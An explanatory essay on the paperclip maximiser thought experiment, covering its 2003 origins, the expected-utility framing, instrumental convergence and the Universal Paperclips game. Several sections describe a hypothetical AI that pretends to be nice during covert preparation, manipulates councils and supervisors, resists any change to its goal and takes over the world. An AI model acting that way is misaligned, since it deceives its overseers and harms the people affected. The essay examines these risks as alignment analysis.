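# The paperclip maximiser: knowledge of human culture in the service of a trivial goal

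## What is the paperclip maximiser, and where does the idea come from?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) far more intelligent than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to argue that a highly intelligent machine could have aims that people would find pointless, and could wipe out humanity in pursuing them, without hating people.

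In the usual telling, the machine starts small. In an early version of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, a wiki entry on an online forum that has hosted much of the debate, it might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or begin to manufacture them. It also works on its own intelligence, because a cleverer machine would end up with more paperclips, and each improvement helps it find the next. Eventually nobody can stop it, and it turns the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories, then moves on to the rest of space. Humans die, partly because they might try to switch the machine off and partly because their bodies are raw material. In *Paperclip maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky includes the line "You are made of atoms it can use for something else" among the key ideas of the example.

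The machine in this story may speak every human language, know the world's religions and novels, and predict what people will do better than they can themselves. But it uses this knowledge only to make paperclips.

### The agent and its formula

Yudkowsky defines an expected paperclip maximiser as an agent that takes whatever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. In the more exact version, the agent scores each possible future of the universe by adding up how many seconds each paperclip in it lasts. This scoring rule is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. The function is linear, so every extra paperclip-second adds the same amount to the score, however many there are already.

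The agent's choice can then go into one line:

a* = argmaxₐ Σ_w P(w | a, K) × U(w)

Here a is any action open to the agent, and a* is the one it takes. Each w is a complete outcome, a way the universe might go from now until its end. K is everything the agent knows when it chooses. P(w | a, K) is the probability it gives to outcome w if it takes action a, given K. U(w) is the utility of that outcome, the total of paperclip-seconds. Σ_w means that the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the results, which gives the action's expected utility. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest expected utility.

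Such an agent would take gambles that a sensible factory owner would refuse. Suppose one plan is certain to yield a million paperclips that each last a year, while another has a one in ten chance of yielding twenty million such paperclips and a nine in ten chance of yielding none. The maximiser chooses the second plan because its expected value is two million paperclip-years, compared with one million for the first. The maximiser also has good reason to protect its stock from rust, since a paperclip that lasts a century counts for as much as a hundred that last a year.

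The formula separates what the agent knows from what it wants. Anything the agent learns about human beings goes into K, which affects the probabilities. If it learned Mandarin or read every work of moral philosophy, its predictions would improve but U would not change. This agent separates knowledge from goals by construction, though philosophers dispute whether every mind must do so.

Yudkowsky described the same machine without symbols in a podcast conversation with the writer Sam Harris. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He defined the agent using two questions of fact: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and which policy would produce a very large number of them. A system that repeatedly works out what leads to the most paperclips,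 and then does it, is a paperclip maximiser, and it needs no view about what it ought to do.

A paperclip maximiser does not have to evaluate every possible future of the universe, which no physical machine could do. Yudkowsky allows for a "bounded" maximiser, which has limited computing power and may overlook good plans. It still counts as a paperclip maximiser if, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

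### Wanting things for the sake of paperclips

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final one. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filling out a tax return, which is an instrumental goal for many people. They do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of the things they care about, and hardly anyone would keep doing it if the government stopped requiring it.

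The paperclip maximiser wants other things, such as steel, electricity, factories, better science and its own survival, only as long as they raise the expected number of paperclips. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, a claim he named instrumental convergence. An agent that wanted to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, another of his examples, would also have uses for energy and computers. The maximiser also has an instrumental reason to protect its final goal, because a later version of itself that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips.

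Replacing "maximise" with a modest target would not necessarily make the machine safe. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it checks them, because it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every one meets the specification.

For illustration, suppose the agent's utility is 1 if there are 32 proper paperclips and 0 if there are not, and that after the first count it is 99.9 per cent sure there are. A recount that takes it to 99.99 per cent, with the chance to correct any error it finds, adds 0.0009 to its expected utility. The next recount might add 0.00009. These gains are tiny, but the agent's utility depends on nothing else, so no other action offers more. It therefore keeps testing and acquires more resources so that it can test better.

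Bostrom's case assumes that the agent loses nothing relevant by acquiring extra resources. If its utility function also included even a slight penalty for effort or for disturbing the world, another recount would eventually not be worth making. An agent that wants only 32 paperclips has no such penalty. Even with so small a target, it will seek resources without limit unless its designers build in a reason to stop.

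### The texts of 2003

Yudkowsky made the earliest confirmed public mention of the idea on 11 March 2003, in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition. He wrote that, of the qualities under discussion, the hostile AIs he had in mind would have only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this project seems extremely stupid to humans only because they judge it by their whole moral make-up. He did not present the paperclips as a new idea or explain how a machine would come to have this goal.

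Bostrom presented his version at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and the text was on his website by 5 August. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't meet this definition because it was clever in only one narrow domain. A machine that was brilliant at metallurgy but poor at understanding people wouldn't meet it either.

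Popular versions of the story often leave out the maximiser's social skill. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser in Bostrom's sense would handle people better than any human diplomat or salesman could. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, with only a text interface to the world, might persuade its handlers to release it.

The paper mentions paperclips twice. The first mention is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, under the heading that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom finds it plausible that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to rebel. He finds it equally possible that one could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Here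 he uses the example to warn against reading human psychology into machines, whether out of hope or fear.

In the second passage, Bostrom suggests that well-meaning programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", which could result in a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He then describes a less cartoonish danger. The machine might create a world that people would now judge desirable but that is actually a false utopia, where something essential to human flourishing has been permanently lost.

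Nobody has settled whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom thought of the example first. Yudkowsky's message precedes the conference by more than four months, but Bostrom must have written his paper some time before he presented it. The two knew each other's work, and Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. When Harris asked about the origin in 2018, Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", but said it could still be Bostrom. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message in which he remembered explaining the idea more fully, and nobody has publicly produced one.

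The LessWrong wiki's editors have also been uncertain about the origin. They first credited the idea to Bostrom's 2003 paper, then to conversations between him and Yudkowsky around that year, and finally to Yudkowsky's post on the Extropians list. By June 2004, members of another mailing list, SL4, were treating the example as established. In a message to that list, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky mentions "making lots of paperclips" alongside creating a stable friendly AI, without explaining the phrase.

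### How the machine comes by its goal

The dispute over who had the idea first matters because, on Yudkowsky's account, he and Bostrom meant different things by it. In Bostrom's paper, the fault lies with the people who design the goal system. AI researchers now call this an "outer alignment failure", meaning that people give a machine the wrong goal.

In popular retellings, a paperclip factory owner tells an AI to make paperclips, and the AI follows the instruction too literally. Commenters on *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a LessWrong post from January 2023, defended a version of this reading as useful. They argued that people must be extremely precise when instructing a machine that does exactly what it is told. Otherwise, it will follow the letter of the instruction and defeat its purpose.

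Yudkowsky regards the factory story as a distortion. He told Harris that he had been answering someone who felt that humans had no business constraining minds greater than their own, since whatever such minds created would be worthwhile. He replied that a superintelligence might end up with a more or less random utility function, whose maximum happened to be "a particular kind of tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip". Nobody in this version asks for paperclips. In the MIRI transcript he says that the people at Google are not dumb enough to ask for them, and that the first general AI will come out of a research laboratory that set out to build one, just as the first aeroplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap. His concern is the technical difficulty of getting a particular goal into a machine and keeping it there.

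He has roughly the following mechanism in mind. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing a goal into it line by line. They adjust the system until its behaviour scores well on the examples they give it. Many different internal goals could produce good behaviour on those examples, so training does not guarantee that the system ends up with the intended one. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left many offspring, but it produced people who enjoy sugar and use contraception. A machine that later rewrites itself might drift further from the intended goal. "Inner alignment failure" is the term for a system ending up with a different internal goal from the one its developers intended.

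The shapes are tiny because, if a utility function gives one point for each object of a certain kind, a fixed amount of matter scores the most points when each object is as small as it can be and still count. Yudkowsky has called these objects "squiggles". The LessWrong entry is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, and the revision history of the Alignment Forum entry of the same name indicates that Raymond Arnold made the change. The new text first stated as fact that the original lesson was about inner alignment, but Arnold soon revised it to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this.

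The softer wording fits the evidence better. In his message of March 2003, Yudkowsky does not say how the machine got its goal. An exchange from that May, which survives because Hibbard (2003) quotes it in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, gives some support to his account. It concerned the goal of human happiness, which experts would train machines to recognise in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal, and that the system would seem to work until it had the physical power to replace people with them. So in 2003 he was already thinking about trained goals that would be best fulfilled by a vast number of tiny worthless objects. But somebody had proposed that goal on purpose, and the quoted lines do not mention paperclips.

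The two readings are also closer than the dispute over names suggests. Bostrom wrote that a mistake in the design of the goal system could result in a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and many kinds of mistake fit that description. He never wrote that the programmers wanted paperclips or asked for them, and the story of the greedy factory came later. Some LessWrong readers still objected to the renaming because they thought the paperclip story had acquired its own meaning, and that a claim about its origin was no reason to drop it.

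### Why paperclips, and why only one goal

On either reading, the choice of paperclips was deliberate. According to the LessWrong entry, they were chosen because nobody is likely to build a paperclip-maximising machine, and because paperclips seem harmless and stir no strong feelings. Goals such as curing cancer or winning wars do stir such feelings. A reader who hears of an AI that kills everyone to eliminate cancer may start to wonder about the value of the goal, but would not do so for paperclips.

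Yudkowsky grants that a greater mind might value things that humans can't yet appreciate but would prize if they understood them. Paperclips stand for anything that would be worthless even by that standard. He told Harris that "no matter how long you stare at a paperclip", it still seems pretty pointless.

The argument therefore depends little on the goal being paperclips. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an online encyclopedia page with the same definition, explains that people who predict a paperclip maximiser do not necessarily expect a goal so simple or silly. They expect a goal somewhat different from what humans want, and they think a powerful machine that pursued it to the end would leave a world just as worthless by human standards. Yudkowsky's argument about squiggles would likewise work equally well with giant mechanical clocks. Asked how often an uncontrolled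 superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles, he guessed about one time in four, and added that he could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

The single goal is also a simplification, which theorists use because it makes the calculations easier to follow. Critics often call the machine monomaniacal and doubt that any real mind would be so narrow. Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference. A machine could get two points for every paperclip, three for every staple and a thousand for every giant mechanical clock, with a hundred further terms in its utility function. It would still convert the Earth into things that earn points, and people would not be among them.

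The reply's arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that none of the hundred terms is about people. A term about people could change the outcome a great deal, even if its weight were small. Suppose that the value of each of the other terms levels off as the machine gets more of what it wants. After the first few galaxies of clocks, another galaxy would add almost nothing, and the machine would lose very little by sparing one inhabited planet. Yudkowsky answers that the chance of such a term turning up among a hundred uncontrolled ones is practically zero, as it would be among one or a thousand. He does not think that training on human writing changes this conclusion. He argues that monkeys typing with the letter patterns of English would be vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys hitting keys at random, but would still never do it.

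## What would a paperclip maximiser want with human culture?

A paperclip maximiser would want knowledge of human culture only because it helps the machine make paperclips. Cultural knowledge is what people learn from one another, including language, customs, stories, moral codes, arts, institutions and techniques. All of it belongs in K, the agent's knowledge, and none of it in U, its utility function. If the machine learns that a town reveres an old shrine, it raises its estimate of how likely the town is to fight a plan to build there, but it doesn't come to value the shrine for its own sake.

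This leaves open which parts of culture the machine would bother to learn, and how long they would stay useful to it.

### Knowledge as a means to paperclips

Instrumental convergence, the idea that some means would serve almost any final goal, is the general reason a paperclip maximiser would learn anything. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources among these means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called tendencies to seek such things "basic drives". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that the agent might struggle to resist. A machine could read ten thousand folk tales because they were useful to its goal, without being curious about them.

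An agent that knows more usually decides better, so Bostrom expects agents to want many kinds of information, but not all information. Learning takes time, effort and storage, and an agent that can consult reliable experts may have little use for expertise of its own. He predicts a very strong demand for cognitive improvement, including knowledge, in one special case, where the agent's goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. The paperclip maximiser of the usual story meets both conditions.

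In a footnote, Bostrom gives the standard measure of what a piece of knowledge is worth. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding with the information than without it:

VOI = Σ_s P(s) × maxₐ EU(a | s) − maxₐ Σ_s P(s) × EU(a | s)

Here s is one of the things the agent might find out, P(s) is the probability that s is true, and EU(a | s) is the expected utility of action a if s is true. The first term is the agent's expected utility if it learns s before it acts and can choose a different action for each s. The second is its expected utility if it has to choose one action for every case.

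It follows that free information never lowers the agent's expected utility, because the agent can still do what it would have done without it. It also follows that information is worth nothing to the agent if it will never affect its decisions.

Bostrom warns that this model rests on idealisations that often fail in the real world. It assumes that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake, which is true of a paperclip maximiser by definition. It also assumes that other agents cannot see into its mind. If a town's negotiators could look through the machine's files and found a dossier on each councillor's weaknesses, they might refuse the deal that the knowledge was meant to win.

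### The council and the shrine

Suppose the machine needs a licence from the town council to build a factory that would make 10 million paperclips. The council cares most about either jobs or the town's shrine, and as far as the machine knows, the two are equally likely. In its one pitch, the machine can promise either to create jobs or to restore the shrine and build well away from it. The pitch that fits the council's main concern succeeds with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.2.

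If the machine knows nothing about the town, either pitch succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so it expects 5.5 million paperclips. If it knows the town's culture, it always makes the pitch that suits the town and expects 9 million. The knowledge is therefore worth 3.5 million paperclips, and the machine would give up enough steel to make nearly that many in order to get it. It might read fifty years of council minutes, or learn the songs from the shrine's festival and notice who still turns up to sing them.

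Less reliable knowledge is worth less. If the machine's reading of the town is right four times in five, it expects 7.6 million paperclips, 2.1 million more than it would without the research. The value of its knowledge also depends on what else it could do. If it could make a combined pitch, about jobs and the shrine together, that succeeded with probability 0.85 whichever the council cared about, it would expect 8.5 million paperclips without knowing anything about the town. Full knowledge would then add only half a million. The value of information measures how much the machine's choice improves, not how deep or accurate its understanding is.

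Now suppose that the machine has grown powerful enough to build without a licence. It will do the same thing whatever the council prefers, so knowing the council's preference has no value to it. It could still give the best lecture anyone has heard on the shrine's history and predict how each household in the town would grieve if the shrine were gone. But the shrine has a bronze bell and some iron fittings, and the machine will melt them down if they would yield even a few more paperclips than collecting them would use up.

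An agent that cared about the shrine would act differently on the same knowledge. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips, plus a million if the shrine is standing. This agent would not touch the bell for a handful of paperclips, even with no council to stop it. It would also have a use for facts that the pure maximiser could now ignore, such as whether the worshippers would accept a rebuilt shrine as the same shrine. But it would still dig up the shrine if the ore underneath would make two million paperclips.

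While the licence was still in doubt, the town could not have told these two agents apart, because both would have offered to mend the roof. Bostrom accepts that people might be able to arrange matters so that an agent with a trivial goal serves that goal best by promoting human welfare or acting morally. But if circumstances change and the agent expects to do better by destroying the human species, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

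### What the machine could do with culture

The council example illustrates the use of cultural knowledge for persuasion. Bostrom's 2003 paper names three ways a superintelligence could deal with other agents: kill them, persuade them to change their behaviour, or block their attempts to interfere. Only persuasion is open to a machine that has no factories or weapons yet and can do nothing but exchange text with people.

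Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "social manipulation" as one of six "superpowers" that would matter to a machine trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives its uses as escaping human control, winning support and encouraging the courses of action that the machine wants. To count as a superpower, the machine's ability must substantially exceed that of the rest of civilisation put together, which is far more than it would need to win over one council. Bostrom also thinks that a machine with poor social skills could build better ones for itself if it was good enough at AI research. Researchers can measure how persuasive real AI systems are, but the machine in the thought experiment has this skill by assumption.

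The machine would also need to predict the people who might stop it. If its engineers notice that some steel is missing, they might shut it down that afternoon or wait for a committee to meet, depending on cultural factors such as office hierarchies, professional pride and how the company treats employees who bring bad news. In the takeover story that *Superintelligence 8* summarises, the machine goes through a stage of covert preparation during which it pretends to be nice. To do that well, it needs a very good grasp of what people count as nice. It would study moral codes closely at this stage to learn which actions would raise the alarm.

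The same summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to people with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's. The council example allows for this doubt, because even perfect knowledge of the town raises the chance of success only to 0.9. A councillor may vote against the factory because of a bad night's sleep. Some human behaviour may stay unpredictable however well the machine knows people, and the more of it there is, the less useful their culture is as a guide.

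Trade raises a different problem because other people have to believe the machine. A maximiser would pay for steel only while buying it yields more paperclips than seizing it. Suppose it promises to sponsor a town's yearly festival, which means making 50,000 fewer paperclips, and the town's goodwill lets it make 400,000 more. It will sponsor the festival every year in which the town could still withdraw its goodwill. But if everyone knows which year will be the last, the town can foresee that the machine will not pay for that year's festival, so the town may refuse the arrangement from the start.

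Bostrom describes a solution in which an agent adopts keeping its commitments as a new final goal and lets others verify that it has done so. A machine that did this would no longer be a pure paperclip maximiser, since it would sometimes keep a promise even when that meant fewer paperclips. It could instead leave a large deposit with a bank that the town trusts. Some decision theorists also argue that a machine that wanted only paperclips would keep its word anyway if the town could predict it accurately enough, because machines that keep their word are the ones that get the deals. If the town cannot check anything, the machine needs only to look trustworthy, so it must know what people there take as signs of good faith.

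Science and technique would probably be the most useful part of human culture to a paperclip maximiser at the start. Generations of engineers have written down how to smelt iron, draw wire and keep a factory running, and the machine can read in an afternoon what it would otherwise have to rediscover by experiment. To understand what it reads, it needs human language, including the jargon and jokes in old workshop manuals.

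Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* disagreed about how much of human power comes from such accumulated knowledge. Bostrom begins his chapter by claiming that people dominate the Earth because they have a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals. One reader replied that humans of 20,000 years ago could do little by modern standards, and that cultural technologies such as writing made most of the difference since. Another pointed out that Stone Age people had already spread over the whole planet, while chimpanzees never did. Both points can be true. If the first reader is even half right, a new maximiser would gain more from the world's libraries than from a somewhat faster processor. Knowledge of metallurgy would also stay useful after human councils had lost their power, until the machine's own science surpassed it.

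### Studying simulated people

Instead of relying on libraries, the machine might simulate human beings to learn about their psychology, a possibility Bostrom raises in *Superintelligence*. *On mindcrime* (Thomas, 2017) explains Bostrom's worry that the machine could run cruel experiments on its simulated people. Doing so would harm them, and electronic hardware would let the machine do it much faster than any human could. Bostrom calls this wrong "mind crime". One way to make such a simulation would be whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running the same structure on a computer.

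A maximiser could simulate every member of the council, try each pitch on them a thousand times with different speakers, and delete them afterwards. Suppose ordinary research had already made it 95 per cent sure what the council cared about. It would expect 8.65 million paperclips, and certainty would add another 350,000. The machine would weigh this gain against the cost of the chips and electricity. If the simulated councillors could suffer, it would not count their suffering. All of this could happen inside a computer, so the real councillors might never find out.

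Whether this would be a crime depends on whether a computer simulation can be conscious, which philosophers dispute, and on how much detail the machine needs. For a single fact about one council, a rough statistical model would probably be enough, and nobody supposes that such a model feels anything. Detail would be more useful in situations without precedent, such as a government's response to a new kind of event, where a statistical model has no past cases to work from. But a simulation doesn't have to be accurate to be a victim, because even a poor likeness of a particular councillor could be conscious.

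### *Universal Paperclips*

The game designer Frank Lantz turned the thought experiment into a browser game, *Universal Paperclips*, released on 9 October 2017. The player acts as the machine. At first, each click of a button turns an inch of wire into a paperclip. The player sells the paperclips and spends the income on more wire and on machines that do the clicking. Sales depend on the price and on a percentage labelled "Public Demand", so human taste limits how fast the factory can grow. Schmalzer's *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (2019) describes humanity in this part of the game as both a barrier and a tool.

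In Lantz's game, the AI uses human culture in its marketing. 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, an essay on how Lantz made the game, reproduces research projects from the screen, including a "Catchy Jingle" that doubles the effect of marketing. It takes 45 units of creativity and 4,500 "operations", the game's unit of computing work. "Hypno Harmonics" influences shoppers with "neuro-resonant frequencies" and takes 7,500 operations and one point of Trust. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* bought this upgrade, read that marketing was now five times more effective, and watched public demand climb to 886 per cent.

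The machine's human supervisors grant it trust, and each point of trust lets the player add a processor or more memory. Some points come from production milestones, which get further and further apart, and the player can earn others by pleasing people. According to the fan-written TV Tropes page *Universal Paperclips*, a limerick takes 10 units of creativity and earns one point. A cure for male pattern baldness earns 20, more than a cure for cancer, a solution to climate change or world peace, which earns 12. The baldness cure takes 20,000 operations, while peace takes 30,000 plus 15,000 units of "yomi" (a Japanese term for reading an opponent's mind), which the player collects by running game-theory tournaments. A player who wants paperclips will therefore cure baldness before ending war, despite knowing that ending war matters more.

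The last few points of Trust come from cash gifts to the supervisors. The first gift costs $500,000 and the price doubles each time, so ten cost $511.5 million in total. The player then releases the HypnoDrones, "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors" that bring the whole population under the machine's control. After that, Trust and money no longer matter. The jingles, limericks and cures were useful only while people could say no, and the same was true of the machine's knowledge of the council.

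A reviewer for Vice noticed how little of the human world the player sees. Demand can reach 30,000 per cent, and the reviewer wondered what such a world would look like, and whether it had paperclip jewellery or paperclip religions. Schmalzer explains that the screen displays only what matters to paperclip production. The screen therefore reflects the machine's utility function much better than its knowledge. A real maximiser that had driven demand so high would understand the paperclip religion in detail, because it would need to know which sermons sold the most paperclips.

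Lantz built the thought experiment's assumptions into his game, so the game is not evidence that a real machine would behave this way. It also makes trust much too easy to keep. Hypnotising the customers loses the machine only one point of trust, whereas real supervisors who found out might switch it off. The game is better evidence about its players. They know what peace and poetry are for, yet for a few hours they treat both as ways to make a number go up. Lantz said, in a remark quoted in the Vice review, that an addictive game lets people feel what it is like to be "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". Players can still close the browser, though, and go back to their other goals.

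### Keeping, archiving or discarding culture

Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it now needs less. A maximiser that had taken over the Earth would similarly have less need for its knowledge of human culture, such as table manners and election law, and might discard it.

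A paperclip maximiser would have reason to treat living culture and the record of it very differently. Living culture needs people, and people use land, energy and metal. Once they can neither help nor hinder the machine, keeping them alive only reduces its output. A record uses very little material. Suppose a complete archive of human culture weighed a thousand tonnes, as much as a billion one-gram paperclips. The game's final total is 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips, which matches a rough estimate of the mass of the observable universe in grams. If the machine could make only a billionth of that total, and the archive had a one-in-a-trillion chance of raising its output by one part in a trillion, keeping the archive would still gain it about 3 × 10²² paperclips on average.

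A paperclip maximiser might one day meet another evolved civilisation with its own languages and bargaining habits, and humanity would be the only example it had studied. It would therefore probably record human culture before turning the materials into paperclips, for instance by scanning a shrine before melting down its bell. It would keep the archive until it was sure enough that nobody remained to meet, or until it could work out anything in the archive with fewer resources than it needed to store it.

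Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay on the game, is more hopeful about what would happen to the people themselves. It predicts that an AI clever enough to seize the means of production would almost certainly recognise the value of an intelligence so unlike its own, and would treat humanity as a resource to harness. This seems right while the machine is young. Later, that difference would protect people only if they produced something the machine could not produce more efficiently with the same matter and energy, and a superintelligence, by definition, outdoes the best human minds at almost everything. The essay's idea of harnessing people is also bleak, since it imagines the AI keeping them around to click.

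Another of Bostrom's footnotes suggests a stranger reason for sparing people. A superintelligent agent might think it fairly likely that it is living in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and this could give it reasons to act in ways it would otherwise find wasteful. A paperclip maximiser would leave humanity alone if it believed that whoever ran the simulation would reward it with extra paperclips for doing so. Bostrom says only that such reasons would depend on the agent's guesses about which kinds of simulation are most likely. The agent would need a reason to think its simulators cared about human beings in particular, since they might just as well care about beetles or prime numbers.

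### Could paperclip production breed a culture of its own?

In *Let's make paperclips!* (2026), the computer scientist Venkat Arun suggests that a world devoted to paperclips might develop a culture of its own. Such a world would need enormous amounts of steel, and therefore mining, space travel, new sources of energy and a great deal of science. Its machines might wonder whether they could fuse lighter elements into iron, and they might need play and art to keep thinking creatively. If they ran different versions of their software, some would learn to cooperate, and something that worked like friendship, tribalism or hatred could appear among them. Arun argues mainly by analogy with evolution, which selected only for reproduction but eventually produced music.

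In the game *Universal Paperclips*, the machines have a kind of art that serves paperclip production. Late in the game, some of the player's space probes turn against the mission, and a war follows. The player can then compose threnodies, or laments, for the probes that fell. Each lament earns Honor, which raises the limit on how much Trust the player can place in the remaining probes.

Arun sees that a lot depends on whether a central authority keeps enforcing the goal. Without one, machines that put slightly more resources into copying themselves and slightly fewer into paperclips would gradually take over, and paperclip-making might survive only as a leftover habit. This is the most likely route to a rich machine culture, but it requires the maximiser to fail, and the maximiser would foresee the danger and has every reason to prevent it. Arun compares a civilisation with a central authority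 to a body in which most machines cooperate like cells and a few turn cancerous. Some of these rogue machines might survive on the margins because hunting them all down would take too many resources, and any culture they developed would exist in spite of the maximiser.

The analogy with evolution is weak for art that the maximiser itself might sponsor. Natural selection doesn't plan, so it could not predict that a silent ape would leave more descendants than a singing one. A superintelligence could make that comparison for every song, and it would keep the singing only if no method that used fewer resources produced equally good engineering. Perhaps none would. Nobody knows whether play is necessary for creative thought or is merely how brains like ours come by it. Even then, the machines might make art without experiencing anything. Arun carefully refers to "functional analogues" of love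 and leaves open whether the machines would have inner lives.

Arun grants that all this would be catastrophic for humanity. It might not last for the machines either, because the maximiser would break up the artists and their instruments as soon as their metal was worth more as paperclips than their work was.

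## Can a machine understand what people value without valuing it?

A paperclip maximiser could predict how each household in a town would grieve for the shrine and still melt down its bell. Many readers find this hard to accept because they feel a mind that truly understood the grief would leave the bell alone.

Predicting what someone feels or means is different from feeling it with them, and both are different from being moved to act on it. The feeling that a machine must share people's values to understand them confuses the three. They can occur separately to some extent even in human beings. A nurse may read a patient's fear correctly and feel none of it, yet stay past the end of a shift to help. A visitor may feel the fear so strongly that he leaves the room. A paperclip maximiser is an extreme case. It predicts very well, shares no feelings, and helps people only when helping leads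 to more paperclips.

### How people read minds, and how a machine might

In his January 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky explains why prediction and fellow feeling are so closely tied in humans. Someone might work out from scratch how a car behaves, but a brain is too complicated for that. People can instead make their own, similar brains behave like another person's and see what happens. He calls this "empathy" and connects it with mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal makes a movement and when it watches another animal make it. "Sympathy", in his usage, is smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt.

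He suggests that sympathy began with relatives and then spread to allies. Vampire bats share blood, which takes only a specific urge to feed one's partners, but an animal that winces whenever its friends wince will help them in many more situations. Since the brain already imitated other minds to predict them, sympathy required only a small evolutionary change.

A machine could understand what people value without valuing it by building a separate model of a person, perhaps using methods quite different from its own thinking, and keeping the model's states apart from its own. To imagine how such a machine sees people, Yudkowsky suggests picturing oneself as a woodsaw with levers. Some levers make the saw produce coins and others might make it fire a bullet, so someone who wants coins must learn the right order to pull them in. The maximiser might also display a smile whenever it made a paperclip,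 if that helped it manipulate people who thought of it as a friend.

Neuroscientists dispute how much mirror neurons explain, but the argument needs only the claim that imitation is one of several ways to predict a mind. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, make a similar point in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A human arm needs blood, they write in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, but a robot arm works without it. They guess that a superintelligence would do what people do without being conscious, though their case for danger doesn't depend on this.

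The post *Against empathy-by-default* describes and rejects a rival view. A machine that learns from rewards can't experience every situation, so it needs a model that estimates how rewarding an unfamiliar one would be. If the machine represents someone else's burnt hand much like damage to its own, the model may give both a bad score, and the machine will try to prevent both. But other people's burns don't set off the machine's own reward signal, so the model could learn from further experience to tell the two cases apart. Sympathy of this kind would also depend on what the rewards were for. A machine rewarded only for paperclips might come to value other people's paperclips, but those already count towards a maximiser's goal.

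### The cube maximiser

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the puzzle in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, another entry in the supplement. They imagine an AI that wants only to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. Many people they have met think this amounts to calling the AI stupid. These people feel that anyone who knew what happiness was like could not help choosing it, so the AI must have overlooked something.

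Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine whose goal is to make more cubes has overlooked nothing. It knows what happiness is and that happiness is not a cube. It could rewrite itself to enjoy life, but it correctly predicts that this would not lead to more cubes. They compare it to an excellent driver who doesn't want to go anywhere you would want to go. They also deny that the machine is trapped, since no part of it is trying to escape.

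A critic could say that nobody fully understands joy without having felt it. Philosophers disagree about whether feeling something gives a person new knowledge or only new abilities. If it gives knowledge, a machine without feelings would lack some of what people know about joy. It might make up for this by building a second mind that did feel joy and studying the results. More importantly, the critic would have to show that the missing knowledge would change what the machine did. A person who tastes a mango for the first time learns something and may then want another, but only because people already have an appetite for sweet things.

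The cube maximiser example shows only that there is no contradiction in the idea of a machine that understands happiness and ignores it. It does not settle whether moral truths, if there are any, would motivate such a machine.

### Con artists, anthropologists and psychopaths

People who understand others without caring about them make the machine easier to imagine. A con artist knows when a widow has begun to trust him and what will keep her trusting. But unlike the maximiser, he wants her money for ordinary human reasons, and he probably understands her partly by remembering his own loneliness. He also has sympathy, perhaps for his own children, but withholds it from his victims, whereas a maximiser has no sympathy at all.

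An anthropologist can explain why a sacrifice has to take place at dawn without believing in the god who receives it, so a person can understand a moral code without adopting it. But anthropologists are a poor model for an indifferent machine, because people become anthropologists out of curiosity and usually care what happens to a village after living there for two years. Even before they arrive, they have much in common with the villagers, including hunger and the fear of death.

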